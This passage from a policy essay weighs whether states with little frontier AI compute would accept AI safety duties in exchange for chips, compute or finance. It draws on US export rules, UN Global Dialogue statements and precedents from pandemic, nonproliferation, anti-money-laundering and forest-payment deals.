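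In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The money in these deals goes in the opposite direction from the invented exchange. A rich state with little compute pays for the chips, invests in the supplier's country, and accepts duties in return for access.

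When the US government talks about security, it often means the country's technological lead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the government to build secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in AI compute (CNAS, 2025). It also recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier compute of their own. These recommendations do not oblige American companies to use that lead for safety testing.

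Support in a war may count for more than either. According to a July 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United States relaxed chip restrictions on the Emirates "following support in Iran conflict". A headline is weak evidence of officials' reasons, but if this one is right, the Emirates gained access to chips by acting as an ally, and another state would not have gained it by spending that year building a good AI inspectorate.

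The November 2026 rule on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil still focuses on diversion. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement in July. They can apparently accept Chinese training and still apply for American chips, at least for now.

The American conditions are very different from safety conditions. For example, a medical company with a Chinese parent might want to rent 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre to improve a program that reads X-rays. That rental would bring the data centre under the licensing requirement, because it exceeds the limit of about 750 H100s. An American start-up might want to rent 20,000 H100s in the same data centre to train a general-purpose model, with no plans to test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. That rental would not count towards the limit, even though the start-up's model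 could be far more dangerous.

The American conditions have some safety benefits. A data centre that checks its customers' ownership can more easily spot a suspicious one, and strong security makes it harder to steal a dangerous model. The records and licences could also include a safety duty later. Belfield planned his Secure Chips Agreement as an extension of existing export controls. It would start with a registry of chips, then add audits of who holds them, and then controls in the hardware. It would reinforce the agency's safety rules only in the last phase. American policy already covers part of the early phases, but Washington has not committed to the last one.

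An American licence for a Malaysian data centre could, for example, require the operator to report every training run above a certain size, whoever the customer was. The operator would need to collect little extra information, and Malaysia's government could receive the same reports. But a licence condition would not pay for language testing in northern Nigeria, which would need money from something like the Global Fund.

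### Aid, supply and exchange for safety

Development aid for AI and commercial or strategic supply both exist, although much of the aid money is still a target. Exchanges of AI support for safety commitments have only been proposed. Some programmes, such as the Emirati initiative, belong in more than one row of the table.

| Kind of support | Examples | What the recipient must do | Is safety conduct a condition? | Does it exist? |
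|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development aid | African Development Bank and UN Development Programme initiative; WAICO's training; the aid part of the Emirati initiative; the proposed Global Fund | Use the support for its agreed purpose, and repay any loans | No general safety duty announced | Yes, though the Global Fund is a proposal and WAICO is just starting |
| Commercial or strategic supply | American AI Exports Program; chip sales to the Gulf; Emirati export finance | Pay, buy from the supplier's companies, prevent diversion, or align with the supplier's security policy | Only indirectly, through security and customer checks | Yes |
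| Exchange for safety | Chips for Peace; Secure Chips Agreement; the inducements in MIRI's draft | Regulate frontier AI, accept monitoring, or halt dangerous development | Yes | No, only as proposals |

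## Would states with little frontier compute accept safety duties on these terms?

No government has yet had to respond to a real offer of support in return for safety duties, so the evidence about low-compute states is indirect. It comes from their statements on AI and from similar bargains that many of them have faced over influenza viruses, weapons materials and banking. Their statements on AI are easiest to compare at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers.

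### What governments asked for

The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it opened. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

The ITU ranking is weak evidence that governments care less about safety than everyone else does. ITU gives an order without scores, so safety could be just behind governments' top priority or far behind it. The order also combines the answers of rich and poor governments. And the categories overlap. A government could count training for 25 of its data-centre inspectors as capacity-building, while the donor paying for it counts it as safety.

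The ranking suggests that the two sides have something to trade, because a donor that wants safety can offer capacity to a government that wants capacity more. It can't show how much support a government would want in return for a given duty. Some governments may also dislike the idea of a trade. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and experts, records that governments in the early consultations did not want to have to choose between innovation and safety.

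The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue calls investment and access to technology essential, but doesn't make either conditional on anything the recipients do. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence: AI's promise and its risks, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

This is weak evidence that no government would make an offer. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. Most national speakers had three minutes each, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day. With so little time and nobody to bargain with, a minister will list what the country needs rather than offer commitments.

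### "Capacity before compliance"

The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) comes closer to setting a condition. Uruguay delivered it in Geneva for the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The statement calls transparency, accountability and human oversight essential, and adds that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. In January the G77 had already said that talks on AI governance must come with finance, capacity-building and technology transfer.

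As with Article 4.7 of the climate convention, it is unclear whether the Group means this wording as a condition or only as a prediction. The Group named no sum and no duty. It also proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships, and did not include a fall in AI incidents as a measure.

Indonesia's communications minister put it more bluntly: "Capacity before compliance", according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day. This is a condition set by the recipient, and it matches the order of steps in the hypothetical $40 million exchange, where the inspectors come before the licensing rule. But the capacity she asked for included cloud services, computing resources and AI in local languages, so a course for inspectors would have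 met only a small part of her request.

Other ministers also asked for support without offering a duty in return. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and wanted progress on the proposed Global Fund for AI. India's minister said the world must close the Global South's capacity gaps before those countries can take a meaningful part in governance, although he endorsed human oversight and the prevention of misuse without asking for anything in return. Zimbabwe's minister came closest to a package, with a capacity-building fund, mutual recognition of ethics standards and a pledge to make national rules work together, but she did not make the pledge depend on the fund.

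Brazil has focused on who should lead AI governance. President Lula argued for putting it under the United Nations at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026). The BRICS group of large emerging economies had called for open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology at its 2025 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, according to Cardoso's *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). Open-source models would make a poor conditional reward because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

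The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy lists minimising risks, building capabilities and attracting investment among its aims. It presents safety as something African states need for themselves. In Kigali in 2025, 49 African countries adopted a joint declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion fund. Neither text offers outsiders safety measures in return for finance or technology.

The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up to advise them, goes further. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it calls for technology transfer to be mandatory and for developing countries to help set safety standards and acquire the institutions to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". A donor that funded a testing office in Nigeria would therefore be paying for a safety duty and meeting one of the recipients' own requests.

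No government quoted here offered to accept a specific safety duty in return for a specific amount of support, and no donor asked for one. Britain's minister described a programme that builds AI tools in more than 40 African languages and supports 13 laboratories, but did not mention safety duties in return. Outside government, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks for clear red lines on AI and for a fund to build computing capacity in the Global South, as two separate requests.

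At least one state with little frontier compute has proposed safety measures without asking for anything in return. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. The measures include common terms, incident reports that other countries can read, and methods for evaluating models in many languages. Some governments may need funding only for the running costs of duties like these.

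### Why a government might say yes

A country with no large data centres loses no investment by promising to license them. Its main expense would be staff, which donors could fund. But a promise that requires no sacrifice from the state may have no value to anyone else, as with the Bolivian licence.

Support is also scarce, so a state with no better offer may accept safety duties in return for very little. Uganda's minister told the Dialogue that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI compute. The $3 billion Global Fund remains a proposal, and its design could accommodate a modest duty. The Secretary-General's report on financing, as the South Centre quotes it, would give every country a minimum of skills, compute, data and models "alongside the establishment of a national AI strategy". A government that must write a strategy anyway could include an office for incident reports at little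 extra cost.

People in low-compute states are exposed to AI's harms too. Microsoft's president said in Geneva that 15% of working-age people in the Global South use AI, compared with 27% in the North. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who presented their first report there, said that security and environmental risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. They cited research estimating that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images manipulated with AI.

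There is little evidence for such claims. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes harms in developing countries as under-documented and recommends that those countries lead a review of what happens after companies release their models. Participating governments would learn what harms their citizens face, and developers elsewhere would learn about faults they had missed.

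Governments do act against digital harms that voters can see. In March 2025 Indonesia issued a regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk online platforms, and its minister said that platforms had reportedly closed five million accounts in five months. Nobody paid Indonesia to do this, but the rule protects Indonesian children from harm that their parents already worry about. A donor may care more about AI-assisted biological weapons or the loss of control over powerful systems, which few voters anywhere have experienced. A recipient will usually benefit less from duties that address these risks than from duties that address visible harms, and so will be less willing to share the cost.

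### Why it might say no

A state with little compute today may plan to build more. Kazakhstan told the Dialogue that it is planning a site for at least one gigawatt of AI computing, which is twenty times the threshold for a licence in the invented exchange. A promise that seems easy to keep in a country without data centres could become burdensome within a few years. The G77 insists on "policy space", the freedom to choose a development path later. Fear of losing this freedom is a good reason to refuse a cap on compute or a duty to turn projects away, but a weaker reason to refuse reporting duties, because a country can report a data centre and still build it.

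Many governments also resent rules that others have written. The ITU acknowledges that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in governing it. Pakistan's minister wanted countries that have "just started climbing" to write the standards with those already at the top.

Some states with little frontier compute favour strict rules. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles are not enough and asked for rules that can be audited and enforced. The G77 told the consultations in May that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks. Bahrain is leading early work towards a study of a global AI treaty. The American representative, by contrast, called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security that is agile enough. A non-binding exchange might therefore disappoint some recipients by leaving the leading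 developers too free.

Coercion is another concern. In April the G77 asked the Dialogue to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that usually refers to sanctions, affect developing countries. Its May statement also objected to measures that restrict technology flows. Most of the proposals for an AI exchange use access to chips as the reward, so a government could easily see them as export controls combined with a grant. Two coalitions of civil society groups from the Global South argue that AI innovation has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. A minister who accepted foreign money to inspect data centres on foreign terms might face the same criticism at home.

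Finally, a low-compute state can deal with suppliers that ask for less, such as China through WAICO. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the Shanghai meeting where governments founded that organisation, discusses safety at length, but it calls on the leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models and promises developing countries cooperation that respects their sovereignty. A government without such companies can agree to this without hiring anyone to carry it out.

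### Three governments consider the offer

The UN classes Malawi as a least developed country, its category for the poorest states. Malawi's minister listed unreliable electricity, low foreign investment and expensive data among its problems. He said that countries like his lack scale but must meet the same high standards, so they must accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. Malawi would probably accept an offer to pay for an incident-reporting office and for tests in Chichewa, its most widely spoken language, because it has few alternatives and would give up nothing it already has.

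The problem would be carrying out the duties, because the six people in the reporting office would come from a small pool of skilled staff whom ministries, banks and mobile phone companies also want. The government might sign several such agreements with different donors and staff none of them properly. It would also prefer electricity and computing power to an inspectorate, so a donor that offered only the inspectorate could expect polite agreement but little enthusiasm.

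Indonesia has more choices. It has a large market, its own digital regulations and ambitions in AI. It has signed China's agreement but still needs American licences for advanced chips. Its government would probably accept incident reporting and language testing in return for computing access, especially if Indonesian officials helped to write the standards. It would be much less likely to accept limits on future data centres, and grants for salaries alone would do little to persuade it.

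The United Arab Emirates wants chips, and has already accepted security duties to get them. Finance would not influence it, because it can pay for its own inspectors. It would probably also agree to check customers and report very large training runs if a chip supplier insisted, but it would resist a duty to refuse whole projects, since it is building data centres to attract them. An offer to a state like this would therefore have to consist of technology alone, and only a government that controls the supply of chips can make it.

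### What they have signed so far

Endorsements of the AI summit declarations show what states with little frontier compute will accept when a promise requires nothing of them. The table lists examples for each summit except New Delhi.

| Text | Endorsers | Low-compute states among them | Main content on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the UAE | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; states will cooperate on the risks |
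| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the UAE | States will work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Brazil, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, the UAE | AI should be safe and trustworthy, among several other aims |
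| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92 countries by March 2026 | Most of the 92 | "Secure and trusted AI" is one of seven themes |

The South Centre puts the New Delhi total at 92. The Oxford Internet Institute counted 33 countries with AI chips in public clouds, so at least 59 of the 92 had none.

More countries signed as the texts moved from catastrophic risk towards development, but the change of subject may not be the reason, because Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, while India wanted as many countries as possible in New Delhi. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the texts most concerned with frontier AI without being paid. However, none of the four texts required them to set up an office or pass a law, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would accept duties that cost money.

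Kenya has gone further than signing. In November 2024 it became the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members later compared how models behave in ten languages, including Swahili. One country is a small sample, but Kenya's part in that exercise is the clearest case of a low-compute state contributing to AI safety work that others can use. Its government may have valued taking part in the testing more than a modest grant.

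In New Delhi, several frontier AI companies promised to strengthen their evaluations across languages and cultures. If they keep that promise, they will need people who speak those languages, and states could ask for access to models in return.

### When Indonesia kept its viruses

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). More people had died of H5N1 there than in any other country, so scientists needed Indonesian samples to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. Countries had shared influenza viruses for decades through a network of laboratories that passed suitable strains to manufacturers. Indonesia objected when it learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine without permission. Indonesians probably could not have afforded that vaccine in a pandemic,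 and rich countries had already reserved much of the world's production.

Critics said that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including its own people, since nobody could make a well-matched vaccine without recent samples. The pressure worked all the same. After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It works as follows:

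1. Countries share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential through the WHO's network.
2. A vaccine manufacturer that wants samples signs a contract with the WHO. It chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine or reserving 10% at affordable prices.
3. Manufacturers that use the network together pay about $28 million a year, half of its running costs in 2010. The money goes mainly to preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

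The framework does not legally bind states, but the contracts bind the companies. AI negotiators could copy that structure. States would make political promises to report incidents and test models, and developers that wanted the results would sign contracts to provide access or money. A recipient could then enforce its claim against a company, though not against a government.

The yearly payments have arrived, but the promise of vaccines is untested because no influenza pandemic has begun since 2011. A government could stop its manufacturers from exporting vaccines. During the 2009 pandemic, Australia required its vaccine producer to supply Australians first. An AI company's contract would carry the same risk, because the company's government could restrict exports of models or computing services.

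Governments have since tried to extend the bargain to other diseases. Under the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, participating manufacturers would get access to samples and genetic data, and would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators found this exchange the hardest part to settle in three years of talks on the main text, and they left its details to an annex that governments planned to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex, and in early 2026 governments still disagreed about how firmly companies must commit before they can use the samples and data.

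### What could a low-compute state withhold?

Indonesia had leverage because others urgently needed something only it could supply. Some governments already speak of data in this way. The head of Libya's Presidential Council told the Dialogue that Africans have refused to give up their natural resources and also refuse to let others exploit their data. The South Centre wants countries to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource.

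Language data is harder to withhold than virus samples, because developers have already copied much of the world's public text and can hire Hausa speakers in London. A state that threatened to withhold its data might find that developers already had enough. Even virus samples have become less necessary, since a company can now design some vaccines from a genetic sequence posted online.

An incident report is closer to a virus sample, because it describes a danger that may appear first in one place and later spread. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may notice the fault in its records. But the developer cannot see what happens when a clinic in Lilongwe runs an open-weight model on its own machine, so the clinic's report may be the only evidence. Withholding reports would leave other patients at risk, including patients in Malawi, and deprive donors of the information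 they need to judge what they are paying for.

Sites for data centres are the strongest bargaining asset. Companies that have built in Johor or Abu Dhabi cannot move the buildings, and few places can quickly supply hundreds of megawatts. States with such sites can ask for a good deal, but they need financial help least. Some poorer states have minerals instead. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 and drew foreign companies into processing it there. A mineral producer could try to trade supplies for computing power, though that bargain would have no particular connection with safety.

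Most of the poorest countries can offer AI developers only what the developers could get elsewhere. They would have more leverage as a group, since a single African system for reporting incidents in dozens of languages would be hard to replace. If they negotiate separately, they depend on donors who value the safety duties for their own sake.

### Duties that came without payment

Powerful states have sometimes demanded safety measures and paid for few of them. In April 2004, after investigators had exposed a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. States must secure materials and control exports, for example. Several developing countries complained that a fifteen-member council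 was making law for everyone.

The resolution gave states six months to report on what they had done, and most missed the deadline. By the early 2020s, all but a handful had sent at least one report, although many still had large gaps in their laws, especially on biological materials. The resolution invites states to help those that need it, but it created no fund, so a poor state has to request help and hope that a donor agrees. For a government dealing with armed groups or epidemics, terrorists with nuclear material can seem a remote problem, and a report is the easiest way to satisfy the UN. AI safety duties without funding would probably produce similar reports from states that have no frontier data centres.

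Governments react faster when refusal is expensive. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, writes legally non-binding standards against money laundering. It publishes a "blacklist" of countries it considers dangerous to deal with and a "grey list" of countries that have promised to correct serious weaknesses. Banks treat customers from listed countries with suspicion. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

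Listed countries usually respond. Between 2000 and 2006, all 23 of the countries and territories on an earlier blacklist changed their rules enough to get off it. The United Arab Emirates joined the grey list in March 2022 and left it in February 2024, after promising reforms and increasing its penalties for money laundering. No grant would have persuaded such a rich government, but it could not ignore a threat to its position as a financial centre. Access to chips could work the same way for states that can afford them.

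Pressure more easily gets countries to pass laws than to apply them well. In 2022 the Task Force reported that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively. A data centre that checks its customers also has to find out who really owns them. The threat of losing chips might persuade a parliament to require those checks within a year, but the country would still need staff trained to trace a customer through shell companies to the developer renting the chips.

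## What could keep both sides to a non-binding exchange?

A low-compute state that starts checking data-centre customers in return for chips risks the supplier stopping deliveries once the rule is law. The government would then have to pay its inspectors out of its own budget or repeal a law it had just defended in parliament. The supplier risks the state taking the chips, or downloading a model, and then letting the checks lapse. Neither side can sue over a political promise, so each needs some other protection.

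### Who goes first

Suppose donors offer support worth $12 million for duties that will cost the state $9 million. If the donors deliver everything first, they can lose $12 million and the state can lose nothing. If the state performs everything first, it can lose $9 million. They could instead split the exchange into three stages:

1. The donors pay $4 million. The government then hires and trains its inspectors, at a cost of $3 million.
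2. The government brings the rule into force and carries out the first inspections, which cost another $3 million. The donors then pay a second $4 million.
3. The donors open a computing account worth $4 million over the year. The government inspects the remaining data centres for $3 million.

A side's exposure is what it has handed over without yet receiving anything in return. Here the donors' exposure never exceeds $4 million and the government's never exceeds $3 million, so if one side doesn't deliver, the other can stop after losing one instalment. The donors risk even less in the third stage, since they can close the account after a month.

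The arithmetic understates the possible loss when a step has lasting effects. Inspectors still expect salaries after the third stage, so if donors leave, the government keeps losing money until it dismisses the inspectors. It could limit that loss by giving the rule an expiry date. A supplier of chips or model weights has a worse problem, because the harm these goods can do doesn't depend on their price. It should transfer such goods last or exclude them.

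The third and final stage is also a problem, because the government acts last and has no further instalment to lose, so it may skip the inspections. Donors who foresee this may never open the account, and a government that expects them not to has less reason to keep its commitments in the second stage. In theory, this reasoning extends back to the first stage, and neither side cooperates at all. Real governments rarely reason that far ahead, and they have reputations with other donors to protect, but making the last stage renewable, with no fixed final year, would still be sensible.

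### Do donors stop paying?

Paying in instalments protects donors only if they are willing to withhold the next one. The World Bank's record is discouraging. From the 1980s, its structural adjustment loans paid governments in instalments, called tranches, as they carried out agreed economic reforms such as opening up trade or selling state companies. The Bank itself concluded in 1992 that borrowers had met about half of its conditions, yet it had released nearly all of the money.

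Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, assembled data on 220 of these reform programmes. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its management, had judged whether each programme met its objectives. Of the 182 programmes with nearly complete data, 36% had failed. Domestic politics alone predicted the result correctly in three out of four cases. A recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years.

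The Bank's actions seemed to matter much less. Successful loans had 45 conditions on average and failed ones had 44, and the loans were of similar size. Staff spent about 50% more time supervising the failed loans, but only because they were trying to rescue them. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for this, they found no sign that extra effort had helped. They advise donors to look for governments that already want to reform, since donors cannot create them.

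Every programme in the study had a loan, so the study can't show whether offering money made reform more likely. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, accepts that conditions will not produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, but argues that aid has had some useful influence on policy.

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 adjustment programmes and found that the share of the money paid out was unrelated to whether the government had reformed. He blames donor agencies' practice of committing money to a country first and deciding later whether to release it, when they have no other use for it. An official who withholds a payment gains nothing and may have a smaller budget the next year.

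Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, reports that many country departments of the Swedish aid agency paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2% of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed.

Political friendship can also keep a lender from enforcing its conditions. Kilby, in *The political economy of conditionality*, studied World Bank payments to 97 countries with adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. He counted a country as a friend of the United States in a given year if it voted with Washington more often on the UN votes Washington called important than on UN votes in general. Poor economic performance went with smaller payments to the other countries, but had no significant link to payments to friends. The evidence is indirect, because Kilby had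 no data on the conditions of individual loans and used inflation and exchange rates instead. Only 13% of his observations came from countries that were not friends, so the evidence of stricter treatment comes from a small part of the data.

An AI donor might be stricter than the Bank was, because it would lose something it wanted for itself if the recipient stopped controlling re-exported chips. A government that abandons an economic reform mostly harms its own citizens. But an aid ministry funding AI inspectors would face the same pressure to spend its budget, and a government that supplies chips to an ally has the motive Kilby describes.

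Svensson's remedy is a kind of tournament in which the donor commits one sum to a group of countries and later divides it according to how well each has performed. Money withheld from one country then goes to the others. Recipients might collude, and he expects managers in aid agencies to resist losing their discretion. In an AI version, a prize for the fewest incidents would give governments a reason to hide them, so donors would have to reward complete reports or tests that others can repeat.

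### Paying only for results

Norway has tried to avoid the problem by paying for forest protection after the results have been measured. In November 2009 it offered Guyana up to $250 million by 2015 to keep its rainforest standing. Guyana used satellite images to measure how much forest it lost each year, and an outside firm checked the figures. Norway based its payments on a price of $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide emissions that the two governments counted as avoided.

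The governments had to estimate how much forest Guyana would have lost without the payments. It had been losing only about 0.03% a year, so a baseline taken from its own past would have earned it almost nothing. The governments averaged that figure with the 0.52% typical of developing countries to get a baseline of 0.275%. Guyana could therefore clear forest faster than before and still be paid, although the payment shrank as losses rose and stopped at 0.1%.

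Norway paid Guyana more than $200 million. In 2019, Anand Roopsind and colleagues compared Guyana with a weighted mix of other countries and estimated that it lost 35% less tree cover between 2010 and 2015 than it would have without the programme. They estimated that this avoided 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. On that estimate, Norway paid over $15 per tonne, three times the official price. Tree-cover loss rose again after the payments ended.

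Like Guyana in 2009, a state without large data centres has done little of what donors want to prevent. If donors paid it for each unlicensed data centre it did not host, they would have to guess how many it would otherwise have hosted, and the government would want a high estimate. Donors could avoid this guess by paying for completed work, such as a test of a model in Hausa that somebody else has repeated.

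Norway's agreement with Indonesia shows what can go wrong for the recipient. In a letter of intent signed in May 2010, Norway offered up to $1 billion, some to pay for preparations and most to reward verified cuts in emissions from deforestation. The following year, Indonesia suspended new permits to clear primary forest and peatland. Deforestation stayed high for several more years, and the first cuts that qualified for a reward came in 2016 and 2017. In 2020 Norway agreed to pay about $56 million for emissions cuts of 11.2 million tonnes.

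Norway had still not paid the $56 million in September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement and gave this as the reason. Norway replied that the two governments were still discussing the legal arrangements for sending the money to Indonesia's new environment fund. They signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway then paid.

Paying only after results protected Norway but left Indonesia waiting. Eleven years after the letter, Indonesia had restricted its permits but received no payment for its results. It could walk away because $56 million is a small sum for a government of its size. Malawi could not afford to hire six people for an incident-reporting office and wait years to be paid back. In an AI exchange, donors would probably have to pay for staff and equipment in advance, and pay by results only for the work the staff then do.

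### Promises that wait for other promises

Some of the risk comes from third parties. A donor may fear that other donors will leave it with the whole bill, and Malaysia may fear that data-centre customers will move to Thailand if it checks them. Each could make a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have joined. The Paris Agreement came into force this way in November 2016, after at least 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's emissions had ratified it. The European Union offered to raise its 2020 target for cutting emissions from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it never judged the condition met and kept the target at 20%.

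Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested a simple version of the idea. Each member of a group names a number *k* and promises to contribute if at least *k* members contribute in total. The mechanism then picks the largest group of contributors for which every contributor's condition holds. Suppose three of five donors say "if at least three of us pay", another says "only if all five pay", and the last refuses. The first three pay, and the fourth keeps its promise without paying because its condition was not met.

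*Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (Reischmann, 2015) describes the laboratory version, in which people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and either kept them or invested them all in a common project. Each investment gave everyone in the group 6 points. If all five invested, each finished with 30 points, but a player who kept the 10 while the other four invested finished with 34. With ordinary voluntary contributions, a player always did better by keeping the points. But if all five had promised to invest only if everyone did, a player who dropped out would finish with 10, because the others wouldn't invest either.

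Most of the 195 participants were students in Heidelberg. Over the last ten rounds, 93% of players who could make conditional pledges invested, compared with 60% of those who could only say yes or no. In a harder setting, players knew only what the project was worth to themselves, and each had a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing from it. Among those who stood to gain, the rates were 81% and 53%. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) later let players choose how much to give. When everyone knew what the project was worth to the others, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that nobody could have gained without somebody else losing.

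Governments differ from these students in important ways. The computer collected the points as soon as a player's condition was met, but a finance ministry can still refuse to pay. The students also needed practice, since the two methods produced similar contributions in the early rounds and the conditional one produced more only later. Donors that refill a fund every three years would need 60 years for 20 rounds. In the harder setting, cooperation also fell sharply at the very end, partly because some players tried to free-ride and caused the whole arrangement to collapse.

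The students also had equal or nearly equal stakes. But if one government supplies most of the chips, a promise by everyone else to act "if at least ten of us join" would achieve little unless that government is among the ten. Even in the laboratory, an outcome with four contributors and one free-rider counted as stable, much as Barrett's argument about renegotiation would predict for donors.

Conditional pledges look most useful among neighbouring host countries. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand could each adopt customer checks that take effect only once all three have enacted them. With only three countries involved, each could monitor the others, and any country that held out would bring back the competition all three wanted to avoid.

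### Five devices, and what AI does to them

Donors can give the money to a third party before the recipient acts. A trustee that already holds the second $4 million can pay it even if an election changes the donor's government, as one did during South Africa's coal partnership. Norway used the World Bank as trustee for Guyana's money. The deposit protected Guyana in case Norway changed its mind, but Guyana's government complained that approvals were slow and that money it had earned sat unused.

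A trustee can't do the same for most AI goods. Unused computing time can't be saved for later, chips lose value in storage, and a company can't deposit a model it hasn't trained yet. The trustee could hold enough money to rent computing time from another supplier, but that helps only if another supplier will sell. The trustee also has to follow its written instructions. If it must pay once the government has licensed every cluster above 50 megawatts, it will pay even if dangerous training has since moved to smaller sites that the rule doesn't cover. The parties could let a technical panel change the threshold for future instalments, but not for work already done.

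Small renewable instalments limit what either side can lose and let the parties revise their duties as the technology changes. But renewal becomes a habit. Easterly (2005), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, found that none of the 20 countries that received the most repeated adjustment loans between 1980 and 1999 achieved both reasonable growth and freedom from serious policy distortions, yet lenders had kept lending to them. An instalment should therefore lapse unless somebody certifies performance, and there should be another use for the unspent money.

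Some of the most valuable transfers aren't easy to divide into short stages either. A university will not hire engineers and plan a research programme around computing time it might lose in three months. Yearly renewal with six months' notice would suit it better, but the supplier would then have to keep the account open for half a year after a breach. That may be acceptable when the breach is a late report, but if someone is using the account to train a dangerous model, the supplier needs to be able to suspend it the same day and argue afterwards.

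The parties need a judge for that argument. The auditor in the precise specimen clause would count only what the donors had delivered, but a judge should also examine the recipient's performance, so that neither side can excuse its own lapse by inventing one by the other. Kilby's results suggest that having many member countries doesn't make an international body impartial. He thinks reformers should consider how such bodies are governed and financed, and perhaps even where they are based. An AI panel could have members chosen by both sides, a budget paid in advance, and no role in approving the projects it judges.

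The panel would still have trouble finding independent members, because many of the people who can tell whether a model is dangerous work for the companies that build such models, or hope to. Safety standards would also keep changing. A government might faithfully run the tests agreed in January and learn in September that a new kind of system passes all of them but is still dangerous. The government would have kept its promise, so the panel should say so and release the money, even while it recommends different tests for the next year.

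Publishing who has delivered what costs less than any of the measures above. It also makes it harder to default unnoticed, which matters when the exchange is enforced mainly through reputation. In *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements*, Odedokun (2003) could compare 22 donors' pledges with their payments over three decades because usable yearly figures existed, and found that the share of pledged aid they paid out was rising. An AI exchange should publish the donors' deliveries on the same page as the recipient's reports, because otherwise only the recipient could be embarrassed by a failure to deliver.

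Safety information is harder to publish than aid figures. An attacker could use a detailed incident report to repeat the incident, and an inspection may reveal a company's secrets. The parties could announce that a report arrived on time but share its contents only with the judge and the affected developers. They should be wary of publicly ranking governments by incident count, because a government with a good reporting office would look worse than one that never asks for reports.

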